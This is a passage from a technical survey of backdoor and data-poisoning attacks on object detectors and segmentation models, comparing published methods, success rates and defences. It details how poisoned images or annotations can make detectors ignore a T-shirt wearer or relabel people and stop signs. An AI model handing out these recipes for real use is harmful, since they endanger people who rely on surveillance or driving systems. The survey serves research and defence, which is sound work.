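Photographs are usually larger than a detector's input, so the training software shrinks them, often to 416 × 416 pixels for YOLOv4. People look at the pictures before this step. The attacker prepares a picture that shows one scene at full size and a different one after shrinking. This is possible because fast resizing methods skip most of the pixels. When an image shrinks to a fifth of its width and height, each new pixel replaces 25 old ones, but linear interpolation computes it from at most four of them, so the attacker needs to alter only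 those.

Let $S$ be the large picture that people should see, $T$ the small one that the detector should see, and $\Delta$ the alteration. The attacker solves

$$\min_\Delta \; \|\Delta\|_2^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\text{scale}(S + \Delta) - T\|_\infty \le \varepsilon,$$

which asks for the smallest change to $S$ that makes the shrunken picture match $T$ to within $\varepsilon$ at every pixel.

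In the disappearance attack, $T$ shows a bicycle, a passer-by and a person in a blue T-shirt with a cartoon bear on it. $S$ is the same scene with the person in the T-shirt edited out, and the boxes around the bicycle and the passer-by are correct. After shrinking, the person in the T-shirt reappears without a box, so the detector learns to treat the T-shirt as background. Anyone who wears that shirt can then go undetected. In the misclassification attack, $S$ has a dining table where the person stands in $T$, so after shrinking, the correct "dining table" box is around the person.

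$S$ and $T$ have to match everywhere else. When the researchers used an unrelated photograph as $S$, its boxes did not line up with the objects in $T$. The detector still missed the wearer, but it also missed bystanders and bicycles, and attempts to cause misclassification almost never worked.

The researchers added their pictures to VOC and filmed people wearing the shirt in 16 videos. With 20 carefully chosen poisoned images out of 14,041 (0.14 per cent), YOLOv4 failed to detect the wearer in 90 to 94 per cent of cases, averaged over the videos. Two random sets of 20 had success rates of 94 and 59 per cent. The second set probably did worse because many of the people in it had their backs to the camera, which hid the bear. Another set of 20 had a success rate of 95 per cent on YOLOv4 but only 36 per cent on CenterNet, another one-stage detector, where reaching 98 per cent required a poisoning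 rate of 0.5 per cent. For misclassification, 20 images had a success rate of about 93 per cent on Faster R-CNN, while the rate on CenterNet stayed below 80 per cent even with 0.5 per cent of the images poisoned.

The attacker must know the input size and the resizing method. Most people keep the defaults, and YOLOv4 has three common sizes, so an attacker could prepare a set of images for each size, about 60 images in total.

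### An umbrella as the trigger

An annotator who can't alter the photographs has to use a trigger that is already in them. *Clean-Image Backdoor* (Chen, Lou and colleagues, 2023) used combinations of classes as triggers to attack multi-label classifiers, which list the classes in a picture without locating them. If the trigger is "pedestrian, car and traffic light", the annotator removes "traffic light" from the labels of every training image that contains all three. Other versions add a class that isn't in the image or swap one class for another. The attacks succeeded up to 98 per cent of the time. With the number of poisoned images fixed at 280, success fell as the combination grew from two classes to six.

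Boxes give an annotator more to work with, because they record where things are. In *CIS-BA*, the trigger is a spatial relation between two objects, such as a person under an umbrella. (*Phantom* also uses two interacting objects, but its attacker adds boxes and controls the training.) The attacker can change annotations and nothing else: no edited images, no new images and no influence on training. With $p$ for the person's box and $u$ for the umbrella's, in corner format, the trigger is present if

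$$x_1^u < x_1^p, \qquad x_2^p < x_2^u, \qquad y_1^u < y_1^p < y_2^u.$$

The person's box must lie between the umbrella's left and right edges, and the top of the person's box must fall within the umbrella's height. A pedestrian at (460, 190, 500, 290) under an umbrella at (440, 165, 520, 205) meets these conditions. If the umbrella moves 25 pixels to the right, the trigger is no longer present because the umbrella's left edge, now at 465, is to the right of the pedestrian's left edge at 460.

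A short program can find every such pair from the annotation file alone. The attacker then changes "person" to "stop sign", or deletes the person's box. In COCO's training set of 118,287 images, 1,779 images contain a total of 3,645 matching pairs. Poisoning all of them would affect 1.5 per cent of the images, but less than half a per cent of all annotated objects.

The researchers fine-tuned YOLOv3 and YOLOv8 on this data and tested them on nine phone videos. In six, the umbrella stayed overhead while the light, angle and distance changed, and the attacks worked in 98.8 to 99.7 per cent of frames on average. In the other three, people moved the umbrella around. The attacks worked in 95.4 to 98.0 per cent of frames on average when the relation held, and were triggered by mistake in 0.5 to 3.9 per cent when it didn't, so the detectors had learned more than to react to any umbrella. The highest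 rate of mistaken triggering in a single video was 11 per cent, and many of that video's frames were close to the boundary of the definition. Attacks on both objects at once, such as turning the person into a stop sign and the umbrella into a boat, also worked at least 95 per cent of the time.

YOLOv3's internal scores support the idea that it responded to the person and umbrella together. The network predicts on several grids. On a coarse one, the "stop sign" score rose for the person under the umbrella but not for two other people in the picture. A finer grid showed no such effect, probably because each of its cells draws on too little of the image to include both objects.

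These rates are less reliable than they would be with 17,000 independent frames, because consecutive frames of a video are nearly identical. The three videos with a moving umbrella show only two people and two umbrellas in total.

*CIS-BA* gives 0.9 per cent as the minimum poisoning rate, or about 1,065 COCO images, and success levelled off above that. If a relation appears in too few images to reach this rate, the attacker is supposed to pick a more common one, since there is no way to add examples. The figure comes from one video, one detector and misclassification attacks only, so it is a rough guide.

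The minimum matters because annotators rarely see a whole dataset. An annotator who labels a tenth of COCO would see about a tenth of its umbrellas, in 0.15 per cent of the images. Honest colleagues would label the rest correctly, contradicting the rule the attacker wants the model to learn. *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* (2024) makes the same point about classifiers. If an attacker wants cloudy weather to be the trigger but can relabel only some of the cloudy pictures, the correctly labelled ones weaken the backdoor. A labelling company, or a group of workers acting together, is therefore a more plausible attacker than a lone crowd worker.

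### Triggers that no training image contains

Work on classifiers suggests that an annotator may not need a natural trigger at all. Jha, Hayase and Oh (2023), in *Label Poisoning is All You Need*, start from an arbitrary trigger, such as a faint wave pattern, and look for wrong labels on clean images that produce the same backdoor. They first train an ordinary backdoored model on images with the trigger and save its weights along the way. From a saved set of weights $\theta_k$, a training step on the poisoned images leads to $\theta_{k+1}$. A step on clean images with adjusted labels leads to $\phi_{k+1}$. The method adjusts the labels to minimise

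$$\frac{\|\theta_{k+1} - \phi_{k+1}\|^2}{\|\theta_{k+1} - \theta_k\|^2},$$

the distance between the two results relative to the length of the step. If it were zero at every step, training on the clean images would reproduce the backdoored model exactly. The adjusted labels are probabilities, so at the end the method picks the images where a wrong class leads by the most and gives them that class outright.

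CIFAR-10 has 50,000 small training images. Giving 1,000 of them (2 per cent) wrong labels made the model misclassify 99.4 per cent of trucks with the wave pattern, while accuracy on ordinary images fell by less than 2 percentage points. Black and white patches in the corners worked equally well. With a trigger of three altered pixels, the same number of wrong labels made the model misclassify only 21 per cent of trucks.

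Researchers disagree about how widely this method works. Jha and colleagues found that labels designed for one network still worked 98 per cent of the time on a related one, with 1,500 labels changed, but only 40 per cent of the time on a large pretrained transformer. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Stealth-Potency Trade-off in Clean-Image Backdoors with Generative Trigger Optimization*, report that the method depends heavily on knowing the victim's architecture and fails on harder datasets. Their own method trains an image generator to find a naturally occurring feature unrelated to the classes, such as a background colour. It worked 97.9 per cent of the time on CIFAR-10 with 0.5 per cent of labels changed.

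They also tested the attack on segmentation, using VOC. With 1 per cent of the data poisoned, the model's error relative to the attacker's desired output fell from 1.21 to 0.30, while its error on clean images hardly changed. These are mean squared errors, so they don't show how many pixels the model assigned to the attacker's class. Jha and colleagues tested only classifiers, so their results don't show whether wrong boxes could make a detector respond to an arbitrary trigger.

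### What a dataset owner can see

An owner can look at the photographs, at the annotation file, or at the boxes drawn on the photographs.

| Attack | Photographs alone | Annotations alone | Boxes drawn on photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise patches (Cheng and colleagues) | Patches in odd places | Nothing wrong | Patches, with correct boxes |
| Shrinking picture (*TransCAB*), full size | Little or nothing | Nothing wrong | Little or nothing |
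| Shrinking picture, at the detector's input size | A person in a T-shirt | Nothing wrong | A person without a box, or with the wrong class |
| Umbrella (*CIS-BA*), relabelled | Nothing wrong | Stop signs under umbrellas | A person labelled "stop sign" |
| Umbrella, deleted | Nothing wrong | Umbrellas with nobody under them | A person without a box |

Paying a second annotator to redo some of the work would reveal the umbrella attack, because the two sets of boxes would differ. It wouldn't help against the clean-label attacks, since an honest annotator viewing the images at full size would draw the same boxes again. Owners who take their own photographs and send them out for annotation are exposed to altered annotations rather than altered images. *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* notes that many of them consider this safe because most known backdoors require altered images.

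An image that reveals a hidden scene when shrunk is the hardest alteration to see but the easiest to disable. The researchers tested published detection methods on 34 altered and 34 ordinary images. The most sensitive method missed 29 per cent of the altered images and wrongly rejected 56 per cent of the ordinary ones. Shrinking every image in two steps, with a random size in between, destroyed the hidden scene. Using an input size that the attacker didn't expect also destroys it.

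Spot checks work much better against some attacks than others. At a 5 per cent poisoning rate, a random sample of 200 images would contain about ten with noise patches. For the umbrella attack, the expected number is three. With 20 poisoned images in VOC, the sample would probably contain none.

Even if inspectors find a person without a box, they may take it for an ordinary mistake. Sophos' *Self-driving car dataset missing labels for pedestrians, cyclists* reports that staff at Roboflow, a computer-vision company, checked 15,000 images in a public driving dataset by hand and found problems in 4,986 of them, a third of the total. The problems included hundreds of unlabelled pedestrians, apparently missed by accident, so three more would not stand out. Deliberate errors all share a circumstance, such as the person being under an umbrella, but inspectors would have to think of sorting the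 missing people by that circumstance to notice the pattern.

Test results can provide that clue. A natural trigger that occurs in 1.5 per cent of the training images should occur in about the same share of an unpoisoned test set, and the model will get those images wrong. For COCO's 5,000 validation images, that means around 75 pictures with umbrellas. The effect can be very visible in a single class. When Xu and colleagues repeated the class-combination attack of Chen and colleagues on VOC 2007, the mean score over all classes was 91.8, but the attacked class scored 74.8. Their own trigger left that class at 93.5 but had a lower success rate (67.5 per cent instead of 87.5).

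In *CIS-BA*, mAP fell by at most 0.9 points, so an owner would have to look specifically at the people the detector missed. That check works only if nobody has tampered with the test annotations. If the same company annotated the test images and made the same deletions, the detector's misses would count as correct.

### Real cases

A search of the web and news coverage found no documented case of anyone deliberately poisoning the boxes, masks or label maps of a detection or segmentation dataset outside research. insidejob's *Data*, an unofficial copy of an entry in the catalogue of attacks on AI systems kept by MITRE, a US research organisation, lists outside labelling services as a route for attackers. It marks the technique as observed in real attacks, but that status covers tampering with data supplies in general.

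The deliberate poisoning that makes the news targets systems other than detection and segmentation models. TechRadar's *Anti-AI activists want to corrupt the data models learn from* covers artists who use the tool Nightshade to make their pictures harder for AI systems to learn from, and campaigners who want to flood the web with bad information. The examples in ExecutiveGov's *Securing Defense AI Against Data Manipulation* concern language models, even though the article is about military systems, many of which rely on detectors.

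The lack of known cases is only weak evidence that nobody has tried. A working backdoor stays hidden until someone uses it, and a dataset owner who finds a few hundred pedestrians missing from the annotations will normally blame careless annotators and correct the file.

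## Whether attacks on detectors hold up under stricter and physical tests

Nearly all the success rates reported so far come from the researchers who designed the attack and chose how to measure its success. In January 2026, *BadDet+* re-ran several of the best-known attacks under the same rules and found that some of them mostly failed. *BadDet+* also introduces its own attack, so its researchers had an interest in making the older ones look weak, but most of their criticisms are easy to check.

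### Two boxes on one car

A misclassification attack can leave the true "car" box beside the new "bus" box. The attack success rate (ASR) doesn't account for the leftover box, so *BadDet+* also reports the true detection rate (TDR), the share of attacked objects that the detector still finds under their original class.

The table shows misclassification results on COCO as ASR/TDR percentages. DINO is a more accurate successor to DETR.

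| Attack | FCOS | Faster R-CNN | DINO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues | 99.5 / 75.9 | 99.5 / 44.7 | 99.3 / 58.3 |
| *BadDet+* | 99.3 / 2.8 | 99.5 / 3.2 | 97.3 / 1.5 |

Chan and colleagues' attack has an almost perfect ASR, but subtracting TDR shows that it replaced the original class on about 55 per cent of objects with Faster R-CNN, 41 per cent with DINO and 24 per cent with FCOS.

If the "bus" box has higher confidence than the leftover "car" box, a program that keeps only the most confident box at each spot would discard the "car" box. Neither ASR nor TDR shows which box has the higher confidence.

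### A low mAP without missing objects

Luo and colleagues inferred from a steep fall in mAP that their backdoor makes a detector miss any object with the trigger on it. But false boxes lower mAP too. If a detector ranks two false "car" boxes above the correct one for every car, precision never rises above one third, so the average precision for cars doesn't either, even though the detector still finds every car.

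This seems to have happened in the re-test. With Luo and colleagues' attack, only 44 per cent of the attacked objects disappeared for Faster R-CNN and 29 per cent for FCOS, even though the mAP on images with triggers was 3.8 and 4.9, low enough to suggest that the detectors missed almost everything. The two measures are not fully comparable, because the mAP images apparently had a trigger on every object, while the ASR test put a trigger on one object at a time. Some of the gap may come from triggers reinforcing one another when an image contains several.

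The next table gives the percentage of objects that vanished on COCO. It includes two repairs that *BadDet+* tests: deleting boxes instead of shrinking them to zero, and varying the size of the patches that Cheng and colleagues scatter over the background.

| Attack | FCOS | Faster R-CNN | DINO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues, zero-size boxes | 28.7 | 44.4 | 97.9 |
| The same, with boxes deleted | 35.1 | 39.7 | 97.4 |
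| Cheng and colleagues, patches of one size | 33.4 | 38.2 | 32.2 |
| The same, with patches of random sizes | 55.2 | 61.9 | 79.9 |
| *BadDet+* | 97.0 | 98.5 | 97.6 |

Some of these attacks also damaged the detector badly enough for its owner to notice. Zero-size boxes cut the mAP of Faster R-CNN on clean images from 37.0 to 20.4. On DINO, where the older attacks did best, deleting boxes lowered clean mAP from 50.4 to 38.0. The new attack lowered it to 44.4, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's claim that the attack preserves clean performance. On the other two detectors, though, it lowered clean mAP by only about one point.

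### A penalty for recognising the object

In the new attack, the attacker adds a term to the training loss that punishes the detector for recognising an object with the trigger on it. For every predicted box $j$ whose IoU with such an object $i$ exceeds a limit $\rho$, the term is

$$P = \sum_{i,j} -\log\big[1 - \sigma(z_{j,v_i} - \gamma)\big], \qquad L = L_{\text{detector}} + \lambda P.$$

Here $z_{j,v_i}$ is the detector's raw score for the true class, $\sigma$ is the function that turns a raw score into a number between 0 and 1, $\gamma$ sets how much confidence the attacker will tolerate, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. With $\gamma$ at zero, the penalty is 4.6 for a "car" box with a confidence of 0.99, 2.3 for one at 0.9, and 0.1 for one at 0.1. The authors call this a log barrier because the penalty grows without limit as confidence approaches 1.

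The penalty only suppresses the true class. The normal loss, computed on the altered annotations, trains the detector to predict "bus" instead if the attacker relabelled the car as a bus, or nothing if the attacker deleted its box. For detectors such as Faster R-CNN, whose class probabilities sum to 1, the formula uses the true class's score relative to all the others.

The authors also argue mathematically that the penalty is enough to create a backdoor and leaves predictions on clean objects unchanged to first order. They assume, among other things, that the trigger's features are uncorrelated with those of ordinary objects. DINO's loss of six points suggests that real detectors don't fully separate the two.

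The new attack adds a term to the victim's loss, which someone who only supplies images or annotations can't do. The attacker has to run the training or tamper with it, as a company hired to train the model or the publisher of a pretrained one could. The attacker in these experiments also started from a detector that already worked well and poisoned half of the images, compared with 30 per cent in Chan and colleagues' misclassification attacks. The new attack's scores therefore measure what a dishonest trainer can do, not the danger from poisoned data.

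### When poisoning alone is enough

The authors go further and conclude that data poisoning on its own is unreliable. Their best evidence comes from tests with higher poisoning rates. On FCOS and Faster R-CNN, Chan and colleagues' attack still left duplicate boxes even when every eligible image was poisoned. With Luo and colleagues' attack, higher rates made more objects disappear but greatly reduced accuracy on clean images.

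But their own tables contain large exceptions. Luo and colleagues' attack, which needs no control of training, removed 98 per cent of objects on DINO. On the Mapillary Traffic Sign Dataset, a collection of street photographs, Chan and colleagues' attack on YOLOv5 had an ASR of 96.6 per cent and a TDR of 3.1. The penalty attack did worse on both measures, with an ASR of 92.0 per cent and a TDR of 7.5. The paper proposing the penalty acknowledges that the best penalty weight for misclassification on this detector is zero, which turns the attack back into the older one.

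According to an appendix, Chan and colleagues' attack works only on DINO and YOLOv5, and only at poisoning rates above 50 per cent. The figures just given seem to contradict the claim about poisoning rates, since the main experiments used each attack's original rate.

*BadDet+* suggests that some predictions from FCOS and Faster R-CNN can keep the old class because these detectors train several overlapping predictions for each object, whereas DINO and YOLO match one prediction to each object. It adds that YOLO's classification loss penalizes even a modest leftover probability for the original class, while the loss in DINO and FCOS gives little weight to examples the model already gets right. The matching explanation is doubtful, because YOLOv5's standard training code matches several candidates to an object, and DINO, which does match one to one, still reported the original class for 58 per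 cent of objects on COCO. On traffic signs, the same attack on DINO left only 6 per cent.

Disappearance is supposed to be harder to achieve on every detector because ordinary background predictions far outnumber the few poisoned examples. This explanation fits FCOS and Faster R-CNN but does not account for DINO's 98 per cent.

The results suggest that whether poisoning alone works depends on the detector and the dataset. An attacker who plants data on the web without knowing which detector someone will train on it can't count on success, but one who knows that the victim uses YOLOv5 has much better odds.

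### Triggers that change size or place

A sticker looks smaller to a camera the farther away it is. In the *BadDet+* tests, the trigger is a blue square whose side is a tenth of the object's shorter side, up to a maximum of 24 pixels. The car in the street photograph would get a 9-pixel square. The tests exclude objects whose shorter side is under 40 pixels, because their triggers would be smaller than 4 pixels.

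Cheng and colleagues had trained and tested with patches of one fixed size. When the patch scaled with the object, their attack's success rate fell from 62 to 38 per cent on Faster R-CNN, from 56 to 33 on FCOS and from 51 to 32 on DINO. Training with patches of random sizes removed the gap. *Robust Backdoor Attacks on Object Detection in Real World* (2023) had already criticised earlier attacks for working only digitally. It proposes scaling the trigger with the attacked object and training on the image disturbances that the detector handles worst.

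*DETOUR*, from April 2026, measures what happens when the trigger moves around the image. It attacks DETR and pastes the trigger at positions 50 pixels apart across each test picture, then averages the success rates:

$$\text{TRE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \text{ASR}_i$$

TRE stands for "trigger radiating effect", the paper's term for a trigger's tendency to work near its training position. The baseline is a patch that was always placed in the top left corner. The table gives success rates in per cent for a 50-pixel trigger, both in that corner and averaged over the image.

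| Goal | Fixed patch, corner | Fixed patch, average | *DETOUR*, corner | *DETOUR*, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn every object into a person | 85.2 | 4.5 | 84.7 | 82.6 |
| Shift every class by one | 84.8 | 7.3 | 83.1 | 79.1 |
| Hide one class | 99.6 | 9.7 | 99.8 | 99.4 |
| Hide everything | 96.7 | 16.2 | 97.7 | 90.6 |
| Invent objects of one class | 100 | 27.4 | 100 | 99.6 |
| Invent objects of any class | 100 | 58.3 | 99.7 | 96.9 |

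Over the six goals, the fixed patch averages 94 per cent in its corner and 21 per cent over the whole image. The decline starts close to the corner. In a preliminary experiment, a 50-pixel patch averaged 51 per cent over positions in an 80-pixel square at the corner. Alternating between two training positions raised the average over the whole image from 6 per cent to between 17 and 47 per cent, but the attack still worked mainly near those two positions.

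Changing the patch's size also made the attack less successful. A patch trained at 50 pixels worked 87 per cent of the time at that size, about 70 per cent at 100 pixels and less than 10 per cent at 10 pixels.

*DETOUR* fixes this by varying the trigger during training. It uses photographs of a mug taken from many angles and pastes one into each poisoned image at a random size and place. The average success rate rises to 91 per cent. The attacker controls the training here as well, but the published loss is the ordinary one, so the varied data probably explains most of the improvement. Chan and colleagues' results with randomly placed triggers also support this explanation.

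Every reported test pasted photographs of the real mug into finished images, so the results don't show that a mug on a table would work. The dataset is also uncertain. The paper names COCO, yet 50 rounds of training took 64 minutes on one graphics card. With COCO's 118,000 images, that would be about 1,500 images a second, far too fast for DETR. Class names such as "aeroplane" and "motorbike" also belong to VOC, so the detector may have trained on that much smaller collection.

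### Stickers on real signs

In *On the Credibility of Backdoor Attacks Against Object Detectors*, Doan, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) used physical objects as triggers, filming traffic signs from moving cars and using drones to film vehicles. They concluded that the usual method, digitally pasting a trigger into training images, doesn't produce effective real-world attacks on detectors, even though it does on image classifiers.

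Their alternative, as *BadDet+* describes it, is called Morphing, or Morph. The attacker collects pictures of objects with real triggers on them, lays a grid over each training image and inserts these objects into empty cells. The detector therefore learns from photographed triggers with real light and wear. The method needs a separate collection of such pictures, as well as scenes with enough free space, so it suits roads better than crowded rooms.

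In videos by Doan and colleagues, the trigger made the detector classify stop, give-way, keep-left and other signs as a 110 km/h speed limit, and cars as motorcycles. Further clips on their project page, *MORPHING backdoor attack method and in the wild test dataset*, show six kinds of sign going undetected, including stop and give-way.

*BadDet+* used the traffic sign part of the test data released by Doan and colleagues to test four detectors trained on images with digitally pasted blue squares. The table shows misclassification of physical signs, again as ASR / TDR in per cent, averaged over three trigger positions.

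| Detector | Chan and colleagues | Morph | *BadDet+* |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS | 79.8 / 81.2 | 76.7 / 82.7 | 85.2 / 44.4 |
| Faster R-CNN | 94.1 / 99.0 | 75.7 / 84.0 | 89.8 / 26.8 |
| DINO | 79.8 / 22.2 | 42.1 / 34.3 | 81.5 / 18.5 |
| YOLOv5 | 82.1 / 21.8 | 73.7 / 30.1 | 67.7 / 30.9 |

On Faster R-CNN, Chan and colleagues' attack had the highest ASR in the table, but the detector still reported the true class on 99 per cent of the signs (the TDR), so the trigger almost never replaced the true class. The penalty attack is also weaker outdoors. With FCOS, its TDR rose from 7 per cent on digital triggers to 44 per cent on physical ones.

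The results on DINO and YOLOv5 fit poorly with Doan and colleagues' conclusion. On both detectors, ordinary digital poisoning changed the predicted class of well over half of the physical signs and outperformed Morph. However, the re-test wasn't a fair trial of Morph, because it grouped the signs into broader classes and used its own rules for sizing triggers.

For disappearance, digital poisoning did much worse. These are the shares of physical signs that the detectors failed to report, in per cent.

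| Attack | FCOS | Faster R-CNN | DINO | YOLOv5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues, boxes deleted | 14.5 | 0.5 | 70.3 | 35.5 |
| Morph, adapted to hide any class | 15.2 | 7.7 | 54.9 | 50.7 |
| *BadDet+* | 59.6 | 62.0 | 85.2 | 65.6 |

The 0.5 per cent means that a Faster R-CNN found practically every physical sign when the attack failed, so the 62 per cent in the last row can't be due to signs that were hard to see. On digital images, though, the penalty attack had made the same detector miss 95 per cent of signs.

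Attacks on lane detection, a related task, show a similar drop. *Towards Stealthy and Effective Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection* (2025) used traffic cones as triggers on closed roads. The attack succeeded on 57 per cent of 100 photographs taken by day and night, a lower rate than in simulation. Adding artificial rain, blur or occlusion to the photographs lowered the rate to between 45 and 49 per cent.

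### A T-shirt that hides its wearer

Researchers can avoid the gap between pasted and physical triggers by photographing the trigger in use from the start. Zhang and colleagues, who designed the BLINDING and SPONGE backdoors, turned to natural objects after triggers with a fixed appearance failed in real scenes. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Cloaking Backdoor Attacks on Object Detector in Real-World* (Ma, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of this kind. Its trigger is the blue T-shirt with a cartoon bear that *TransCAB* also used, bought online for about $3.50.

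The researchers filmed three volunteers, cut the footage into frames and drew boxes around everybody except the person in a blue shirt with a bear on it. They did draw boxes around people wearing the same shirt in black or yellow, so the detector had to learn the combination of colour and bear. These 552 images made up just under 4 per cent of the training data, and the rest came from VOC.

The main test used 17 phone videos shot indoors, outdoors, at the entrance to an underground car park and on a busy basketball court. None of the wearers had appeared in the training images. On average, the wearer went undetected in about 98 per cent of frames with YOLOv3 and 99 per cent with YOLOv4 and CenterNet. In two more videos, filmed indoors among people who didn't know about the experiment, the wearer went undetected in 100 per cent of frames.

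Some of the footage served as a control. In one video, the wearers walked away from the camera, so the bear on the shirt was out of view, and the detector missed the person in the blue shirt in only 5 of 661 frames. In tests of three blue shirts with other pictures on them, the detector missed the wearer of one shirt 14.5 per cent of the time and almost never missed the wearers of the other two. The authors attribute these misses to the lack of such shirts among the training examples.

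By contrast, Faster R-CNN trained on the same poisoned data missed the wearer in only 14 per cent of frames on average. Most of that average comes from two car-park videos with miss rates above 80 per cent. Across the other 14 videos included, the average was about 4 per cent. Both car-park videos begin in low light, so a comparison with an unpoisoned Faster R-CNN would help show whether the backdoor or the darkness caused the misses.

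Ma and colleagues attribute the resistance to how Faster R-CNN samples its training examples. Its first stage trains on only 256 of the thousands of anchors in each image and picks the background ones at random, so it rarely uses those on the unannotated wearer. To overcome this, they assumed an attacker who controls the training and gives the wearer a correct box, but marks the anchors that match it as background. An added loss term trains the network to represent the image as it would if a grey block covered the wearer. With these changes, the average rose to 94 per cent.

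This agrees with the *BadDet+* results for Faster R-CNN, which resisted poisoned data but became vulnerable once the attacker controlled the training. But the high rates on YOLO and CenterNet, with so little poisoned data and no control of training, count against the broader claim that disappearance by poisoning is always unreliable. The T-shirt attack is easier, though, because the trigger covers much of the person, only one class has to vanish, and the training images show the real shirt. Whether a detector has one stage or two doesn't fully explain the results either, because FCOS has one stage and still found most objects in the *BadDet+* test.

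The attacker also has to anticipate the conditions in which the detector will be used. At first, YOLOv3 missed the wearer in 86 per cent of frames overall, and in only 58 per cent in one basketball video. After Ma and colleagues added 50 images taken in poor light or from far away, the overall rate rose to 98 per cent. The greatest distance in any video was about 10 metres, which a car at 50 kilometres an hour covers in less than a second, so the results apply more directly to security cameras than to driving.

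Several papers seem to use the same material, so they provide little independent confirmation of one another. *Dangerous Cloaking* (2022), an earlier paper led by Ma, reports the same four detectors, 19 videos and roughly 11,800 frames. *TransCAB* describes about 11,350 frames with a T-shirt as the trigger.

### Three scores for the same attack

Reported success rates vary widely for Chan and colleagues' regional misclassification attack against Faster R-CNN on COCO. The original paper reports 62.8 per cent, and *BadDet+* reports 99.5 per cent. Wang, Shen and colleagues reran the attack in *FBAO* as a baseline for one of their own attacks and got 28.2 per cent.

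Part of the difference is how much the new box must overlap the object. Wang and colleagues define an object-based attack success rate (OASR) and an object-based miss-triggering rate (OMR):

$$\text{OASR}_k = \frac{\text{objects given the target class, with IoU} \ge k}{\text{attacked objects}}, \qquad \text{OMR}_k = \frac{\text{objects given the target class, with IoU} < k}{\text{attacked objects}}$$

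In their run, the two figures always add up to about 80 per cent, so a stricter $k$ only moves objects from one to the other. The OASR was 44.1 per cent with $k$ at 0, 28.2 at 0.5 and 19.2 at 0.8. An author could report any of these as the success rate, but none would show whether a box with the true class remained, because OASR, like the older ASR, measures only whether the target class is detected.

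The threshold can't explain the whole difference, since *BadDet+* also used 0.5. Its triggers were solid blue squares scaled to each object, whereas Chan and colleagues blended a fixed-size chessboard into the image at half strength. Leaving out objects too small for a trigger also raises the ASR, because Chan and colleagues found small objects hard to attack. A lower confidence threshold lets in more boxes, which raises the ASR for misclassification and lowers it for disappearance.

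Other papers count different things. Ma and colleagues count video frames, most of them nearly identical to the one before, and *DETOUR* counts an image as a success if at least one object in it changes class. "Poisoning rate" also has several meanings. In *BadDet+*, it is the share of images poisoned for most attacks, the share of objects poisoned for Luo and colleagues' attack, and the probability of filling an empty grid cell for Morph.

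Comparisons within one paper are safer, because the detectors face the same trigger and the same test. On COCO at an IoU of 0.5, Wang and colleagues found that Chan and colleagues' attack worked on 53 per cent of objects with YOLOv5 and 28 per cent with Faster R-CNN. In the *BadDet+* traffic sign tests, the same attack replaced the original class on more than 90 per cent of digitally altered signs with YOLOv5 and at most 14 per cent with Faster R-CNN. The percentages differ widely between the two papers, but YOLOv5 was much easier to poison in both.

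## Attacks on semantic segmentation and what they achieved

To poison a segmentation model, an attacker has to rewrite part of a label map. The published attacks differ mainly in which part they rewrite and where they put the trigger. Li, Li and colleagues (2021) carried out the first such attack in *Hidden Backdoor Attack Against Semantic Segmentation Models*.

### Relabelling the whole map or one class

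Li and colleagues began with the usual method for attacking image classifiers, which gives every poisoned image the same label. They assigned every poisoned image the label map of one road scene, whatever the image showed. In a photograph of a kitchen, the floor would be labelled as road and perhaps the cupboards as sky.

Their other method changes classes selectively. An attack matrix $A$ has one row for each true class and one column for each class that the attacker can assign, with a single 1 in each row. For the classes road, car and pedestrian, in that order, the matrix that turns cars into road is

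$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The second row has its 1 in the "road" column, so every car pixel becomes road. The other rows leave their classes unchanged. If every row has its 1 in the same column, the whole image becomes one class.

The experiments used ADE20K, a collection of indoor and outdoor scenes, and three networks (DeepLabv3, DenseASPP and DANet). The trigger was either a black line 8 pixels wide or an object already in the photograph. The table shows the percentage of relabelled pixels that the models assigned to the attacker's class.

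| Edit to the label map | Images poisoned | Black line | Object already present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace it with a fixed road scene | About 10% | 96.9–98.8 | 63.3–70.2 (grass) |
| Label every pixel "wall" | About 10% | 99.2–99.8 | 50.9–71.6 (wall) |
| Turn only people into palm trees | About 20% | 77.9–83.2 | 71.9–76.1 (wall) |

The first two edits are easy to learn because a network that detects the black line can produce the same map every time, whatever else is in the picture. To turn only people into palm trees, the network has to segment the scene normally and then swap one class. It has to recognise the people first, so the person pixels that it would normally misclassify probably limit the success rate.

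When the trigger was an ordinary object, the selective edit worked best on all three networks, although its poisoning rate was also twice as high. In that setting, labelling everything "wall" lowered the models' mean IoU on clean images by 3.2 to 3.4 points, compared with at most 0.7 points when the trigger was a black line.

Anyone who opened a single poisoned label map would notice a road scene drawn over a kitchen. The later attacks all make selective edits.

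### Choosing the victim at test time

An attack matrix fixes the victim class before training. *Object-free backdoor attack and defense on semantic segmentation* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2023) removed this restriction. According to *ConSeg* (Abbasi, Gong and colleagues, 2025), the attacker puts the trigger on objects of any class during training, and the trained model then mislabels whichever object has the trigger on it. "Object-free" means that the attacker can choose the object after training.

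The object-free attack did less well when other researchers repeated it. In *Influencer Backdoor Attack on Semantic Segmentation*, Lan, Gu and colleagues (2023) measured a success rate of 60 per cent on Cityscapes, a set of German and other European street scenes, compared with 62 to 92 per cent for three versions of their own attack. They give the poisoning rate for this comparison as 10 per cent, but the figures for their own attacks are identical to those from their runs at 5 per cent. The object-free attack, which had the lowest success rate, may therefore have used twice as much poisoned data as the others.

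Abbasi and colleagues describe the attack as changing the class of only the object with the trigger, but *Object-Level Backdoor Attacks in RGB-T Semantic Segmentation with Cross-Modality Trigger Optimization* (2025) groups it with attacks that change every object of the victim class. That paper's own attack targets models that combine colour and thermal images. In each poisoned image, it picks one sufficiently large object, puts the trigger at its centre and relabels only that object's pixels. A matrix can't express this edit because all cars share one row.

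### A trigger on other pixels

The Influencer attack by Lan and colleagues always places the trigger away from the victim, because somebody who wants to hide cars from a self-driving system can't put a sticker on every car but can put one on a wall or a tree. On Cityscapes, the attacker pastes a 55×55-pixel picture of Hello Kitty somewhere outside the cars and changes every "car" label in that image to "road".

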